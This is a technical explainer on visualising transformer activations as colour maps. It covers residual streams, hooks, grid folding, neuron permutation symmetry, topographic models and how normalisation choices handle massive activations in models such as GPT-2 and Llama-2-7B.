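# Colour maps of transformer activations and what they can explain

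## Activations inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It uses a stack of similar stages, called layers, to process a text and compute a probability for each word or word fragment, called a token, that might come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. For each token in the text, a layer of GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019) outputs 768 activations, and a layer of Llama-2-7B (Meta, 2023) outputs 4,096. An activation picture shows these numbers as colours. To make one, someone enters a prompt, stores one layer's output for one token, arranges the numbers in rows and colours each cell by its value. For example, 4,096 numbers can make a square of 64 by 64 cells.

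In *Neural Flow*, the developer valine drew the output of all 32 layers of Mistral 7B, another open model, for a single token. The image helped valine notice when further training had damaged a model, but valine found it "challenging to ascribe meaning to the structures" in it. In *Bird-eye view visualization of LLM activations*, Sergii (2023) fitted several kinds of activation from Llama-2-7B into one image per prompt, for prompts as short as "2+2=", and called the result "probably not especially useful for interpretability", the study of how networks arrive at their outputs.

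"A layer's output" can mean several different sets of numbers. The set a colour map shows depends on where in the computation its maker recorded the activations.

### From a prompt to a prediction

A forward pass is one run of a model from input to output. TransformerLens is a software library that researchers use to inspect language models. Its documentation page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* uses the example prompt "Why did the chicken cross the", where the likely next word is "road".

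A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and each of the six words here is one token. A word's token includes the space before it. In Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. The model starts from different numbers for each token, so a stray space can change an activation picture.

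The embedding step then looks up one learned vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2 small, this vector has 768 entries. GPT-2 adds a second learned vector for the token's position in the text. Llama 2 has no such vector. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (ICLR Blogposts) explains that Llama models encode word order later, by rotating some of the vectors inside attention.

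From here on, each token position has its own running vector, which is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. The word "residual" misleads many newcomers, including McCormick in *Patterns and Messages*, because it suggests a leftover rather than a running total. Each entry of the vector is called a coordinate. GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates per token, and Llama-2-7B has 4,096.

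Each layer contains two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small two-step network). Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual-stream vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$, and $x_i^{(0)}$ for the starting vector. A layer then makes two additions:

$$m_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(x_1^{(l-1)}), \dots, \mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{(l-1)})\big)$$

$$x_i^{(l)} = m_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(m_i^{(l)})\big)$$

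Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the same two updates and leave the Norm out of the notation for simplicity. It matters for pictures, though. In GPT-2, Norm stands for LayerNorm, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. Llama 2 uses RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square:

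$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} z_k^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\gamma$ is the list of learned scales and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. In GPT-2 and Llama 2, the norms inside the layers rescale a copy of the vector on its way into a sublayer and leave the running total unchanged. McCormick describes these norms as interrupting the stream, but only the last one, just before the output, does so in these models. A picture of the raw residual stream therefore shows values at a different scale from those the sublayers receive.

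Attention is the only step that carries information from one token position to another. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, which work in parallel. At each position a head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1:

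$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}\right)$$

The head averages the value vectors using the attention weights $a_{ij}$, and a further matrix expands the result back to 768 numbers. Attention adds the sum of these outputs over all heads to the stream. This is how information about "chicken" and "cross" can reach the final "the" of the chicken prompt, where the model predicts the next word.

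The MLP works on each position separately. In GPT-2 small, it multiplies the rescaled vector by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers, then applies a nonlinear function called GELU to each one to get the neurons' values. It multiplies each value by that neuron's fixed vector of 768 output weights and adds the sum of the resulting vectors to the stream. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 neurons per layer and computes their values slightly differently. Two matrices each produce 11,008 numbers, a nonlinear function acts on one set, and the model multiplies the two sets entry by entry to get the neurons' values (Cancedda, 2024, *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*).

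After the last layer, a final norm and an unembedding matrix turn each position's vector into one score per vocabulary token (50,257 in GPT-2). A softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The model does this at every position at once, so six tokens give six predictions. A text generator uses only the last one.

### Four things to picture, and one to keep apart

The forward pass offers at least four kinds of activation that someone could colour in.

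| Kind of activation | What it holds | GPT-2 small, one layer, ten tokens | Llama-2-7B, one layer, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream vectors | The running total at each token | 10 × 768 = 7,680 | 10 × 4,096 = 40,960 |
| Sublayer outputs | What attention or the MLP adds | 7,680 for each sublayer | 40,960 for each sublayer |
| MLP neurons | Hidden values inside the MLP | 10 × 3,072 = 30,720 | 10 × 11,008 = 110,080 |
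| Attention weights | How much each position draws on each other one | 12 × 10 × 10 = 1,200 | 32 × 10 × 10 = 3,200 |

The ICLR Blogposts project records activations at other points, taking six vectors per layer: the output of each norm, the output of each sublayer, and the stream after each of the two additions. Usage of the word "neuron" also varies outside the field. Ferrando and colleagues use it only for values after the MLP's nonlinearity, and Nanda says in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that there is no such thing as a residual-stream neuron.

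The difference between the stream and a sublayer's output bears directly on the question of what a layer is doing. Software usually returns the running total under the name of a layer's output. A picture of "layer 12" made that way contains everything that layers 1 to 11 added as well, and Nanda notes that this inherited part carries far more information than any one layer's addition. To see only what layer 12 did, one has to subtract:

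$$x_i^{(12)} - x_i^{(11)} = \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream persists until a later layer removes it. This can explain some of what valine saw after deliberately overtraining Mistral 7B on a small dataset, when an abnormality started around layer 10 and cascaded through the layers above. One bad addition at layer 10 would show up in the rows above it even if the later layers added the same things as before the overtraining.

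All four kinds differ from the model's weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. The matrices that compute queries and keys are weights. Attention weights, despite their name, are activations, because they change with the input. *LLM Brainscan*, from the ANU School of Cybernetics, shows the actual weights of a small transformer changing during training. It displays about 30 million trainable parameters on an 8K screen, close to one per pixel. Once training stops, an image of the weights stays the same, whatever text the model processes.

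### The activation tensor

Stacking the residual-stream vectors for one prompt gives a block of numbers with three axes: layers, tokens and coordinates. This is the activation tensor. For a ten-token prompt its size is

- GPT-2 small: 12 × 10 × 768 = 92,160 numbers
- Llama-2-7B: 32 × 10 × 4,096 = 1,310,720 numbers

The count can be slightly higher. Hugging Face's software, for instance, returns the embedding as an extra entry before the first layer, so GPT-2 small has 13 entries and 99,840 numbers.

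A flat image cannot show all three axes (token, layer and coordinate) without rearranging them, so most pictures fix one. valine's heatmap fixes the token and shows 4,096 coordinates at each of 32 layers, or 131,072 values. Fixing the layer instead gives a grid of tokens against coordinates. Fixing the coordinate gives a small grid of layers against tokens, which shows where in the text and at which layers that coordinate's value is large.

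An attention head can use only the current and earlier positions, so the vector at position $k$ depends only on the first $k$ tokens. Only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. Llama 2 models normally receive a special marker before the text, and Cancedda observes that the residual stream at this marker is the same for every input. Colour maps of the marker's activations will therefore be identical across prompts.

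### Recording activations with hooks

A model's weights are stored in a file, but its activations exist only while it runs, and ordinary code discards most of them as soon as the next step has used them. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer*, common implementations make weights fairly easy to extract and activations much harder.

The standard way to record activations is with a hook, a function that a programmer attaches to one part of the model. Each time that part finishes computing, PyTorch, the framework these tools run in, calls the function with the part's input and output. To record, the function copies the output and returns nothing, so the forward pass continues unchanged. The programmer then removes the hook. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a more convenient version, with named recording points throughout the model. For example, "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"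 refers to the residual stream after block 5 (the sixth layer, since the count starts at zero). A single command runs a prompt and stores the activations at all of these points, and a filter can limit this to selected points to save memory.

A hook can also return a new value, which the model then uses in place of the one it computed. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". Setting three neurons in one MLP sublayer to 10 at the last token changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". A recording contains values from an undisturbed run, while an edit like this one tests whether particular values affect the output.

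Either use requires running the model's own code with its weights loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that commercial services that answer prompts over the internet do not give access to intermediate activations. Outsiders therefore depend on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. Large models are still hard to run, since one with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics-card memory. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared machines and runs researchers' recording code there.

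Most published work still uses smaller models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which random guessing gets 25%. What researchers know about activations comes largely from such models, including GPT-2 small.

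## Arranging an activation vector as a grid

An activation vector is a list, so to show it as a rectangle someone has to cut it up. Folding cuts the list into pieces of equal length and stacks them as the rows of a grid. If the entries have numbers starting from zero and the grid is $w$ cells wide, entry $i$ goes to

$$\text{row} = \lfloor i / w \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = i \bmod w$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod" means the remainder after division. The entries fill the grid row by row from the top, going left to right in each row.

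The width is a free choice, and it affects which shapes appear. Take this list of 12 numbers, with large values at entries 1, 5 and 9:

$$(0,\ 9,\ 1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 8,\ 0,\ 1,\ 0,\ 9,\ 1,\ 0)$$

Folding it at width 4 and at width 3 gives

$$\text{width 4:}\ \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 9 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 8 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 9 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \qquad \text{width 3:}\ \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 9 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 8 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 9 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

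At width 4, a stripe runs down the second column because 1, 5 and 9 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. At width 3, the remainders are 1, 2 and 0, so the stripe disappears: two of the large values touch at a corner and the third sits at the bottom left. A list with large values at entries 2, 5, 8 and 11 would show a stripe at width 3 and a slanting line at width 4. A vertical stripe in a folded vector only means that some large values are $w$ entries apart.

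GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates can be arranged in 24 rows of 32. Counting from zero, coordinate 100 is then in row 3, column 4, with coordinates 99 and 101 beside it and 68 and 132 above and below. Llama-2-7B's 4,096 coordinates make a 64 by 64 square, where coordinates 63 and 64 are at opposite edges even though they are consecutive in the vector. People tend to choose these shapes because they fit on a screen. A vector of 768 coordinates can fill 18 different grids, including a single row and a single column, because 768 has 18 divisors.

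### Four common layouts

A folded vector shows one token at one layer. Other layouts keep more of the activation tensor in view and need no folding.

| Layout | Cells for GPT-2 small, ten tokens | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| One folded vector | 24 × 32 | Which coordinates are large at this token and layer? |
| Layers × coordinates | 12 × 768 | At which layers does a coordinate grow or shrink, for this token? |
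| Tokens × coordinates | 10 × 768 | Which tokens have the same coordinates switched on, at this layer? |
| Layers × tokens | 12 × 10 | Where in the text and at what depth are the activations large? |

valine's heatmap of Mistral 7B uses layers × coordinates. The layers × tokens layout is by far the smallest, because it replaces each vector with one summary number. A common choice is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which measures the vector's overall length. It says nothing about how the values are spread. A vector of 768 ones has a norm of about 27.7, and so does a vector with a single entry of 27.7 and 767 zeros.

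### Why neighbouring cells need not be related

The numbering of the entries in an activation vector is arbitrary, and changing it would not affect anything the model does. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph, however, would destroy the image, because neighbouring pixels show neighbouring parts of the scene.

For the neurons of an MLP sublayer, the proof takes one line. Each neuron $j$ has input weights $w_j$, a constant $b_j$ and output weights $a_j$. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes the output for an input $x$ as a sum with one term per neuron, where $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function:

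$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Suppose someone swaps neurons 5 and 900, moving each one's input weights, constant and output weights along with it. The sum then contains the same terms in a different order, so the total is the same. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, give the matrix version. Let $P$ be a matrix that reorders the entries of a vector, and replace the weights $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $PW_1$, $Pb_1$ and $W_2P^\top$. Then

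$$W_2P^\top \sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

The first step works because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and the second because $P^\top$ undoes $P$. One layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, so it has 3,072! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 9,000 digits. The ordering a trained model ends up with depends on its random starting weights.

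*GradMetaNet* (2025) explains that the coordinates of the residual stream can also be reordered without changing the model's output, if the whole model uses the same new order. This works because the layers' additions are entry by entry, and the mean and standard deviation in LayerNorm do not depend on the order of the numbers. The change also requires reordering the embeddings, the norms' learned scales and offsets, and every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it.

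In a picture that stacks layers, a vertical line therefore means something different for coordinates than for neurons. Coordinates are numbered the same way in every layer, so column 300 of a layers × coordinates picture follows one coordinate through the model, and a vertical line there means that this coordinate stays large from layer to layer. Neurons are numbered separately in each MLP sublayer. Neuron 300 in layer 4 and neuron 300 in layer 5 share only the number, so a vertical line in a layers × neurons picture is a coincidence.

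Suppose someone reorders all the neurons of GPT-2 small and draws the activations of both versions of the model on the same prompt. The two versions give the same next-token probabilities, apart from rounding errors, but a ring of bright cells in the first picture would become scattered dots in the second. The ring depends on how the neurons are numbered, so it cannot be part of what the model computes.

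The reordering does not change the number of bright cells or the value of the brightest one. Readers can also compare two prompts cell by cell if the model and the fold stay the same, since each cell then holds the same neuron both times. They cannot compare separately trained models this way. Theus and colleagues had to match up the neurons, attention heads and axes of independently trained GPT-2 models before they could blend the models' weights with little loss of performance.

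The proof does not rule out that training happens to put similar neurons side by side. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) provide a check in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, using a transformer that classifies images. They placed 384 units (neurons or coordinates) on a 16-by-24 grid and found the 16 that responded most strongly to each of 20 image classes. In ordinarily trained models, the 16 units for a class were on average 10.60 cells apart, compared with an expected 10.62 for units picked at random.

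The order of tokens and layers matters to what a transformer computes. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" mean different things and lead to different predictions, and layer 6 needs layer 5's output as its input. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) describes a similar contrast in convolutional networks, which slide small filters over their input. Their hidden neurons have no standard order, but shuffling the positions inside a filter changes what the network does. A bright patch in a layers × tokens picture therefore corresponds to an actual stretch of text and range of layers.

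Folding a real axis, such as token position, can still create false neighbours. *Where Should Diffusion Enter a Language Model?* (2026) describes an experiment that folds 1,024 token positions into a 32 by 32 grid to pass them through an image-generating network. Tokens 32 places apart in the text become vertical neighbours. The paper calls the grid "only an architectural adapter" and does not assume that language has a natural two-dimensional layout.

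### The exception: one attention head per row

One activation vector does have a natural width. Each head in an attention sublayer produces a short vector, and the model joins these end to end before multiplying the result by an output matrix. GPT-2 small joins 12 vectors of 64 numbers, and Llama-2-7B joins 32 vectors of 128, so folding the result into rows of 64 or 128 puts exactly one head in each row. The output matrix has a matching block for each head, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) shows, so the model multiplies each row by its own block.

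In a grid with one row per attention head, each entry is an average taken with that head's attention weights, so a single entry cannot move to another row without changing the model. Whole heads can be reordered, because according to *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), this only changes the order in which the model adds up their outputs. Theus and colleagues also note that any invertible change to the values within a head can be cancelled in the output matrix, so the entries within a row can be reordered too. A bright horizontal band in this grid is therefore meaningful, but vertical stripes and the order of the bands are not.

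Scaling is another invertible change. Doubling a head's values and halving its output weights makes its row twice as bright but leaves the model's output the same. If a row brightens from one prompt to the next, that head's output has grown, but one row may be brighter than another only because the two heads have different scales.

The near-square grids also keep the heads separate, with each head filling exactly two rows at 24 by 32 for GPT-2 small and at 64 by 64 for Llama-2-7B. A 16 by 48 grid for GPT-2 small would put entries from two heads in some rows. After the output matrix, which mixes all the heads into every coordinate, the coordinates no longer group by head. The residual stream of GPT-2 small also has 768 entries and can be folded into 12 rows of 64, but these rows would not correspond to heads or to anything else.

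### A whole model in one image

In October 2023, Sergii made an image of the whole state of Llama-2-7B, having seen many visualisations of transformer internals but none that showed a large model's whole state at once. The left side of the image shows the attention maps in 32 rows, one for each layer. The right side shows 64 rows of activations, alternating between the residual stream and the inside of the MLP. The final output stages are at the bottom. Sergii made images for "2+2=", the start of a factual sentence ("William Shakespeare was born in the year"), and a nonsense sentence ("blue pencils fly over moonlit toasters").

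The image is 1,000 pixels wide, so even if the activations took up the full width, each pixel would have to represent about four of the 4,096 coordinates or eleven of the 11,008 neurons. Sergii shrank the rows with max-pooling, which divides a row into groups of neighbouring entries and keeps only the largest value from each.

Max-pooling keeps isolated peaks. A value of 40 among three zeros stays at 40, while averaging would reduce it to 10. But the pixel no longer shows which of the four entries was large, or whether several were. Large negative values can also disappear. The group (−40, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) becomes 0.3 unless the program takes absolute values first.

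The arbitrary numbering also distorts the picture more here than in a folded vector, because pooling makes the number of bright cells depend on it. Pooling the values 5, 5, 0, 0 in pairs gives 5 and 0, which is one bright cell, but pooling the same values in the order 5, 0, 5, 0 gives 5 and 5, which is two. Pooling over tokens avoids this problem because neighbouring tokens are next to each other in the text. ACT-ViT, an error detector whose image has layers and tokens as its axes instead of coordinates, pools in this way, down to 100 token positions by default, according to *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026).

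Sergii's doubts about the image's usefulness seem fair, since it shows the model's parts and their overall activity but hides most individual values. A commenter, JenniferRM, thought it resembled a plot of firing nerve cells from a neuroscience paper and wondered how much to read into the similarity. In December 2023 Sergii released a tool, *Llama.MIA* (2023), that still draws attention maps but can also switch off attention heads and replace activations with values from another run.

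### Placing similar units together

Since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary, whoever makes a picture can choose a more useful order. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (Krug, Ratul and colleagues, 2022) compares methods for laying out a layer's neurons in two dimensions so that neurons with similar activity are close together. It uses the resulting maps to look for errors and biases in networks and to follow training.

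Neighbouring cells in such a map hold neurons that responded similarly to the inputs used to make the layout. Other inputs could produce a different layout, and two dimensions cannot preserve all the similarities among thousands of neurons.

LLM-MRI, a Python package for transformers, seems from its description to do the same. *LLM-MRI Python module*, by Costa, Figenio and colleagues, describes it as mapping neurons into regions "that aggregate neurons with similar activation patterns". In the paper's example, the package runs true and fake news articles through BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. It then reduces each layer's activations to two dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep similar items close together. Finally, it divides the resulting plane into a grid of cells, for example 10 by 10 for a layer with 768 neurons, and colours the cells separately for true and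 fake articles.

The steps they describe appear to place documents on the map, not neurons. Each article gives one activation vector per layer, which is reduced to one point. The documentation of *LLM-MRI* also suggests this, since a cell's colour depends on how many activations from the whole collection fell into that region. The package includes a check that compares how well classifiers trained on the full and the reduced activations predict the labels, which requires one reduced point per labelled document. Neighbouring cells in an LLM-MRI grid therefore hold articles that the model represents in similar ways. This can help someone see whether true and fake news separate at a given layer, but it does not show which neurons separate them.

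*Explicabilidade de LLMs usando Grafos de Ativação de Regiões Neurais (NRAGs)* (Gomes-Jr, Santanchè and colleagues, October 2025) links the cells of neighbouring layers into graphs and weights each link by the number of documents that passed through both cells. Abstracts about artificial intelligence shared many cells with abstracts about computer vision and few with abstracts about digital libraries, as one would expect. The first results for decoders, the family that includes GPT-2 and Llama, were much worse than those for models like BERT.

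### Training models whose units have positions

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) object in *TopoNets* that rearranging units after training leaves the model's representations unchanged. That is an advantage for someone who wants to examine an existing model, but Deb and colleagues want a topographic model, in which training places units with similar functions next to each other, as they often are in the brain. An early attempt in speech recognition, *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps* (2019), produced more intuitive pictures, but each feature was still spread over too many regions for the pictures to be interpretable.

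There are now at least three designs for language models. The first, by Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025), in *Topoformer*, builds position into the attention sublayer. Ordinary attention multiplies each key entry only with the matching query entry. Topoformer arranges the entries on a square grid and multiplies each key entry with the sum of a local patch of query entries:

$$QK^\top \ \text{becomes}\ QMK^\top$$

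The matrix $M$ contains a one for each pair of entries that are close together on the grid and a zero for every other pair. Neighbouring query entries then contribute to many of the same products, which pushes them towards similar values. A second change restricts the output matrix to local connections. The model has only one head per layer because multiple heads would interrupt the map.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, keep the usual connections and several heads, and change the training objective instead. Their model resembles GPT-2 small but has 784 coordinates, which fit on a grid of 28 by 28. For each attention and MLP output, training adds a penalty

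$$SL = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \mathrm{corr}(r, d)\big)$$

where $r$ lists how strongly the activations of each pair of units correlate over a batch of text, and $d$ lists one divided by the distance between them. The penalty is zero when closeness on the grid matches correlation perfectly. Rathi and colleagues compute it on small random patches of the grid to save time. They also give the units different random positions in each layer, because otherwise the model lowers the penalty by passing the same pattern on from layer to layer.

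Deb and colleagues train TopoNets with a penalty on weights rather than activations. They arrange each MLP's neurons on a sheet as close to square as possible, with each neuron's input weights stacked behind its position. They then blur the sheet and reward the model for similarity between the original and the blurred copy. Neighbouring neurons end up with similar input weights, so they respond to similar inputs.

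A topographic model has a tidier map but may perform worse, so Binhuraib et al. and Rathi et al. compared theirs with ordinary models trained in the same way. IMDB tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, GLUE covers a range of language tasks, and BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of correct and incorrect sentences.

| Model and test | Topographic | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
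| One-layer Topoformer, local queries only, IMDB | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| One-layer Topoformer, both changes, IMDB | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Topoformer-BERT, 16 layers, GLUE | 75.3 | 76.9 with one head, 78.1 with several |
| TopoLM, BLiMP | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| TopoLM, GLUE | 0.68 | 0.65 |

TopoLM was also slightly worse at predicting the next token, with a loss of 3.075 against 2.966 (lower is better). Deb and colleagues trained two small language models, GPT-Neo-125M and NanoGPT, with penalties of various strengths, and found BLiMP scores comparable or close to those of ordinary versions. They expect too strong a penalty to hurt performance, and leave larger models such as Llama to future work.

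The maps of these models do have structure. Rathi and colleagues measured how much more each unit in TopoLM responded to verbs than to nouns, and how clustered these differences were, using Moran's I, which is around 0 for a random arrangement and 1 for perfect clustering. TopoLM scored 0.48 and the ordinary model scored 0.11. In Topoformer-BERT, Binhuraib and colleagues found regions that distinguish sentences about living and non-living things, or concrete and abstract ones, but only weak regions for grammatical agreement. Deb and colleagues shrank the sheets of their GPT-Neo models by 80%, and the models lost little performance, especially after training with a strong penalty, so neighbouring neurons must have had similar functions.

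Clusters in a picture can still be misleading. When Rathi and colleagues blurred the activations to imitate the coarse resolution of a brain scan, the ordinary model's clustering score rose from 0.11 to 0.60, although its units had no meaningful positions. Smooth patches can also appear on a map where most units barely distinguish the two categories being compared. In Topoformer-BERT, they found strong clustering of verb and noun responses, with a score of 0.66, but only about 11% of the units had a statistically significant difference in response to verbs and nouns.

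A model does not necessarily use its topographic map to compute its output. In TopoLM and TopoNets, a unit's position affects only the penalty during training. Shuffling the units along with their weights afterwards would not change the output, so the map is a record of which units behave alike. In Topoformer, by contrast, the connections themselves depend on position.

Ranka and colleagues tested whether such training makes image classifiers easier to explain. They penalised weight differences between neighbouring units, then copied the values of the 16 units most active for a class into a run on an image from another class. In ordinary models, this changed the classifier's scores 1.68 times as much as copying 16 random units did, compared with 2.79 times in models with the strongest penalty. But the most active units were only 6% closer together on the sheet in those models than in ordinary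 ones, so most of them were still far apart. Single units were no more selective for particular classes, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

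## Turning activation values into colours

Colouring a grid of activations takes two steps. Normalisation rescales each activation, and a colour scale then assigns a colour to the rescaled value. Plotting programs commonly store a colour scale as a list of 256 colours, numbered 0 to 255. If normalisation turns an activation into a value $u$ between 0 and 1, its cell gets colour number

$$n = \min(\lfloor 256u \rfloor,\ 255)$$

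Activations with the same colour number look identical. A vector of 4,096 coordinates has far more entries than the map has colours, so many cells must share a colour, and the normalisation determines which ones do.

### Five ways to rescale an activation

Min-max scaling stretches the activations to fill the whole colour scale:

$$u = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Min-max scaling keeps differences in proportion, so a gap of 4 spans twice as much of the colour scale as a gap of 2. It removes the overall size of the numbers, so (1, 2, 4) and (10, 20, 40) both become (0, 1/3, 1). It also hides where zero is, and one extreme value can change the colours of the other cells.

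A z-score measures how far an activation is from the mean $\mu$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Converting activations to z-scores makes unusual values visible but removes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. Z-scores have no fixed range, so someone has to choose limits, such as −3 and 3, and give all values beyond them the end colours. If a program instead maps the smallest z-score to one end of the colour scale and the largest to the other, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ cancel out and the picture is the same as with min-max scaling.

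Percentile clipping moves extreme values to a limit before scaling. The 99th percentile, for example, is the value that 99% of the activations do not exceed. With a lower limit $q_{lo}$ and an upper limit $q_{hi}$,

$$x' = \min(\max(x, q_{lo}), q_{hi}), \qquad u = \frac{x' - q_{lo}}{q_{hi} - q_{lo}}$$

Clipping makes differences among ordinary activations easier to see, but all values beyond a limit get the same colour. Limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles clip about 2% of the cells, even if the data contain no outliers.

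Symmetric scaling puts zero in the middle of the colour scale:

$$u = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{x}{2M}, \qquad M = \max |x|$$

Symmetric scaling lets a reader see the sign of each activation, but it may leave part of the scale unused. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that the two largest activations in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0 over 100 texts. If these are the extremes, a symmetric scale runs from −2,556.8 to 2,556.8, and about a fifth of its colours represent values below −1,507, which never occur.

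A signed logarithm compresses large values while keeping their sign:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{sign}(x)\,\ln\left(1 + \frac{|x|}{c}\right)$$

The result then goes through symmetric scaling, which, unlike an ordinary logarithm, works for zero and negative numbers. The scaling is almost linear for activations much smaller in magnitude than the constant $c$ and roughly logarithmic for much larger ones, so the step from 10 to 100 looks about as big as the step from 100 to 1,000. This makes small and large activations visible in one picture, but differences among the large ones nearly disappear.

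### One huge value among thousands

Sun and colleagues list the sizes of the roughly 40,000 activations that one layer of Llama-2-7B outputs for a short text. The median magnitude (the size without the sign) is 0.2, and the largest is 2,622. Many language models have a few such massive activations, thousands of times larger than the typical one.

The table gives the colour numbers for some of these magnitudes under three normalisations. The range starts at zero, the clipping limit is the 99th percentile, and the logarithm uses $c = 0.2$. The value 5 is not from the list and is included for comparison.

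| Magnitude | Place in the list | Min-max | Clipped at 1.1 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | median | 0 | 46 | 18 |
| 0.6 | top 10% | 0 | 139 | 37 |
| 1.1 | top 1% | 0 | 255 | 50 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 255 | 87 |
| 10.6 | 100th largest | 1 | 255 | 107 |
| 45.7 | 10th largest | 4 | 255 | 146 |
| 2,622 | largest | 255 | 255 | 255 |

With min-max scaling, each colour covers 2,622 / 256, or about 10 units, so the values 0.2 and 5 look identical even though one is 25 times the other. Only about 100 of the 40,000 cells get a colour other than the first, and most of those are too dark to notice, so the picture looks dark with a few bright dots. Showing signs as well makes this worse, because positive and negative values then share the 256 colours and each colour covers about 20 units.

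Clipping spreads the ordinary activations over the whole scale, but 5 and 2,622 look the same, and so do all of the roughly 400 largest activations. The logarithm gives all seven values in the table different colours, but one colour covers a range of about 0.015 near the median and about 95 near the maximum. A massive activation could therefore change from 2,550 to 2,600 between two prompts without any visible difference.

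If the constant $c$ is too small, tiny fluctuations around zero look like strong signals. With $c = 0.001$, for example, an activation of 0.01 would get colour 41. Setting $c$ near the median magnitude avoids this, because values with much smaller magnitudes then stay close to the colour for zero.

Z-scores do not solve the problem of outliers. Suppose one vector has 4,096 entries, one of them 2,622 and the rest close to zero. The standard deviation is then about

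$$\sigma \approx \frac{2{,}622}{\sqrt{4{,}096}} = \frac{2{,}622}{64} \approx 41$$

Entries of 5 and 0.2 have z-scores of about 0.1 and about −0.01, so both look average. The large entry has a z-score of 64. If it were ten times larger, its z-score would still be 64, because the standard deviation would grow with it. With colour limits at z-scores of −3 and 3, each colour covers about 1 unit of activation, so 5 and 0.2 are only about five colours apart.

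Llama 2's RMSNorm would also divide every entry of this vector by about 41. A within-vector z-score can therefore be a reasonable way to see roughly what a sublayer receives, although it leaves out RMSNorm's learned scales.

Engineers who compress models face the same difficulty. To save memory, they often store activations as 8-bit integers, which have 256 possible values, the same number as the colours here. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (Raman, Sharma and Zhang, 2025) explains that outliers cause large rounding errors and make the compressed model less accurate. One method it describes, Olive, handles massive activations separately from the rest. Someone making a colour map can do the same by clipping the outliers and printing their values next to the grid.

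### Which activations share a scale

Each of these formulas uses constants, such as a minimum and maximum or a mean and standard deviation. The scope of the normalisation is the set of activations used to compute those constants. Two colour maps captioned "z-scores" can look very different because their scopes differ.

For the full activation tensor of Llama-2-7B on a ten-token prompt, the common choices are:

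| Scope | Pairs of constants | What a reader can compare | What disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector | 320 | Coordinates at one token and layer | Differences in size between tokens or layers |
| One layer | 32 | All cells within a layer | Differences in size between layers |
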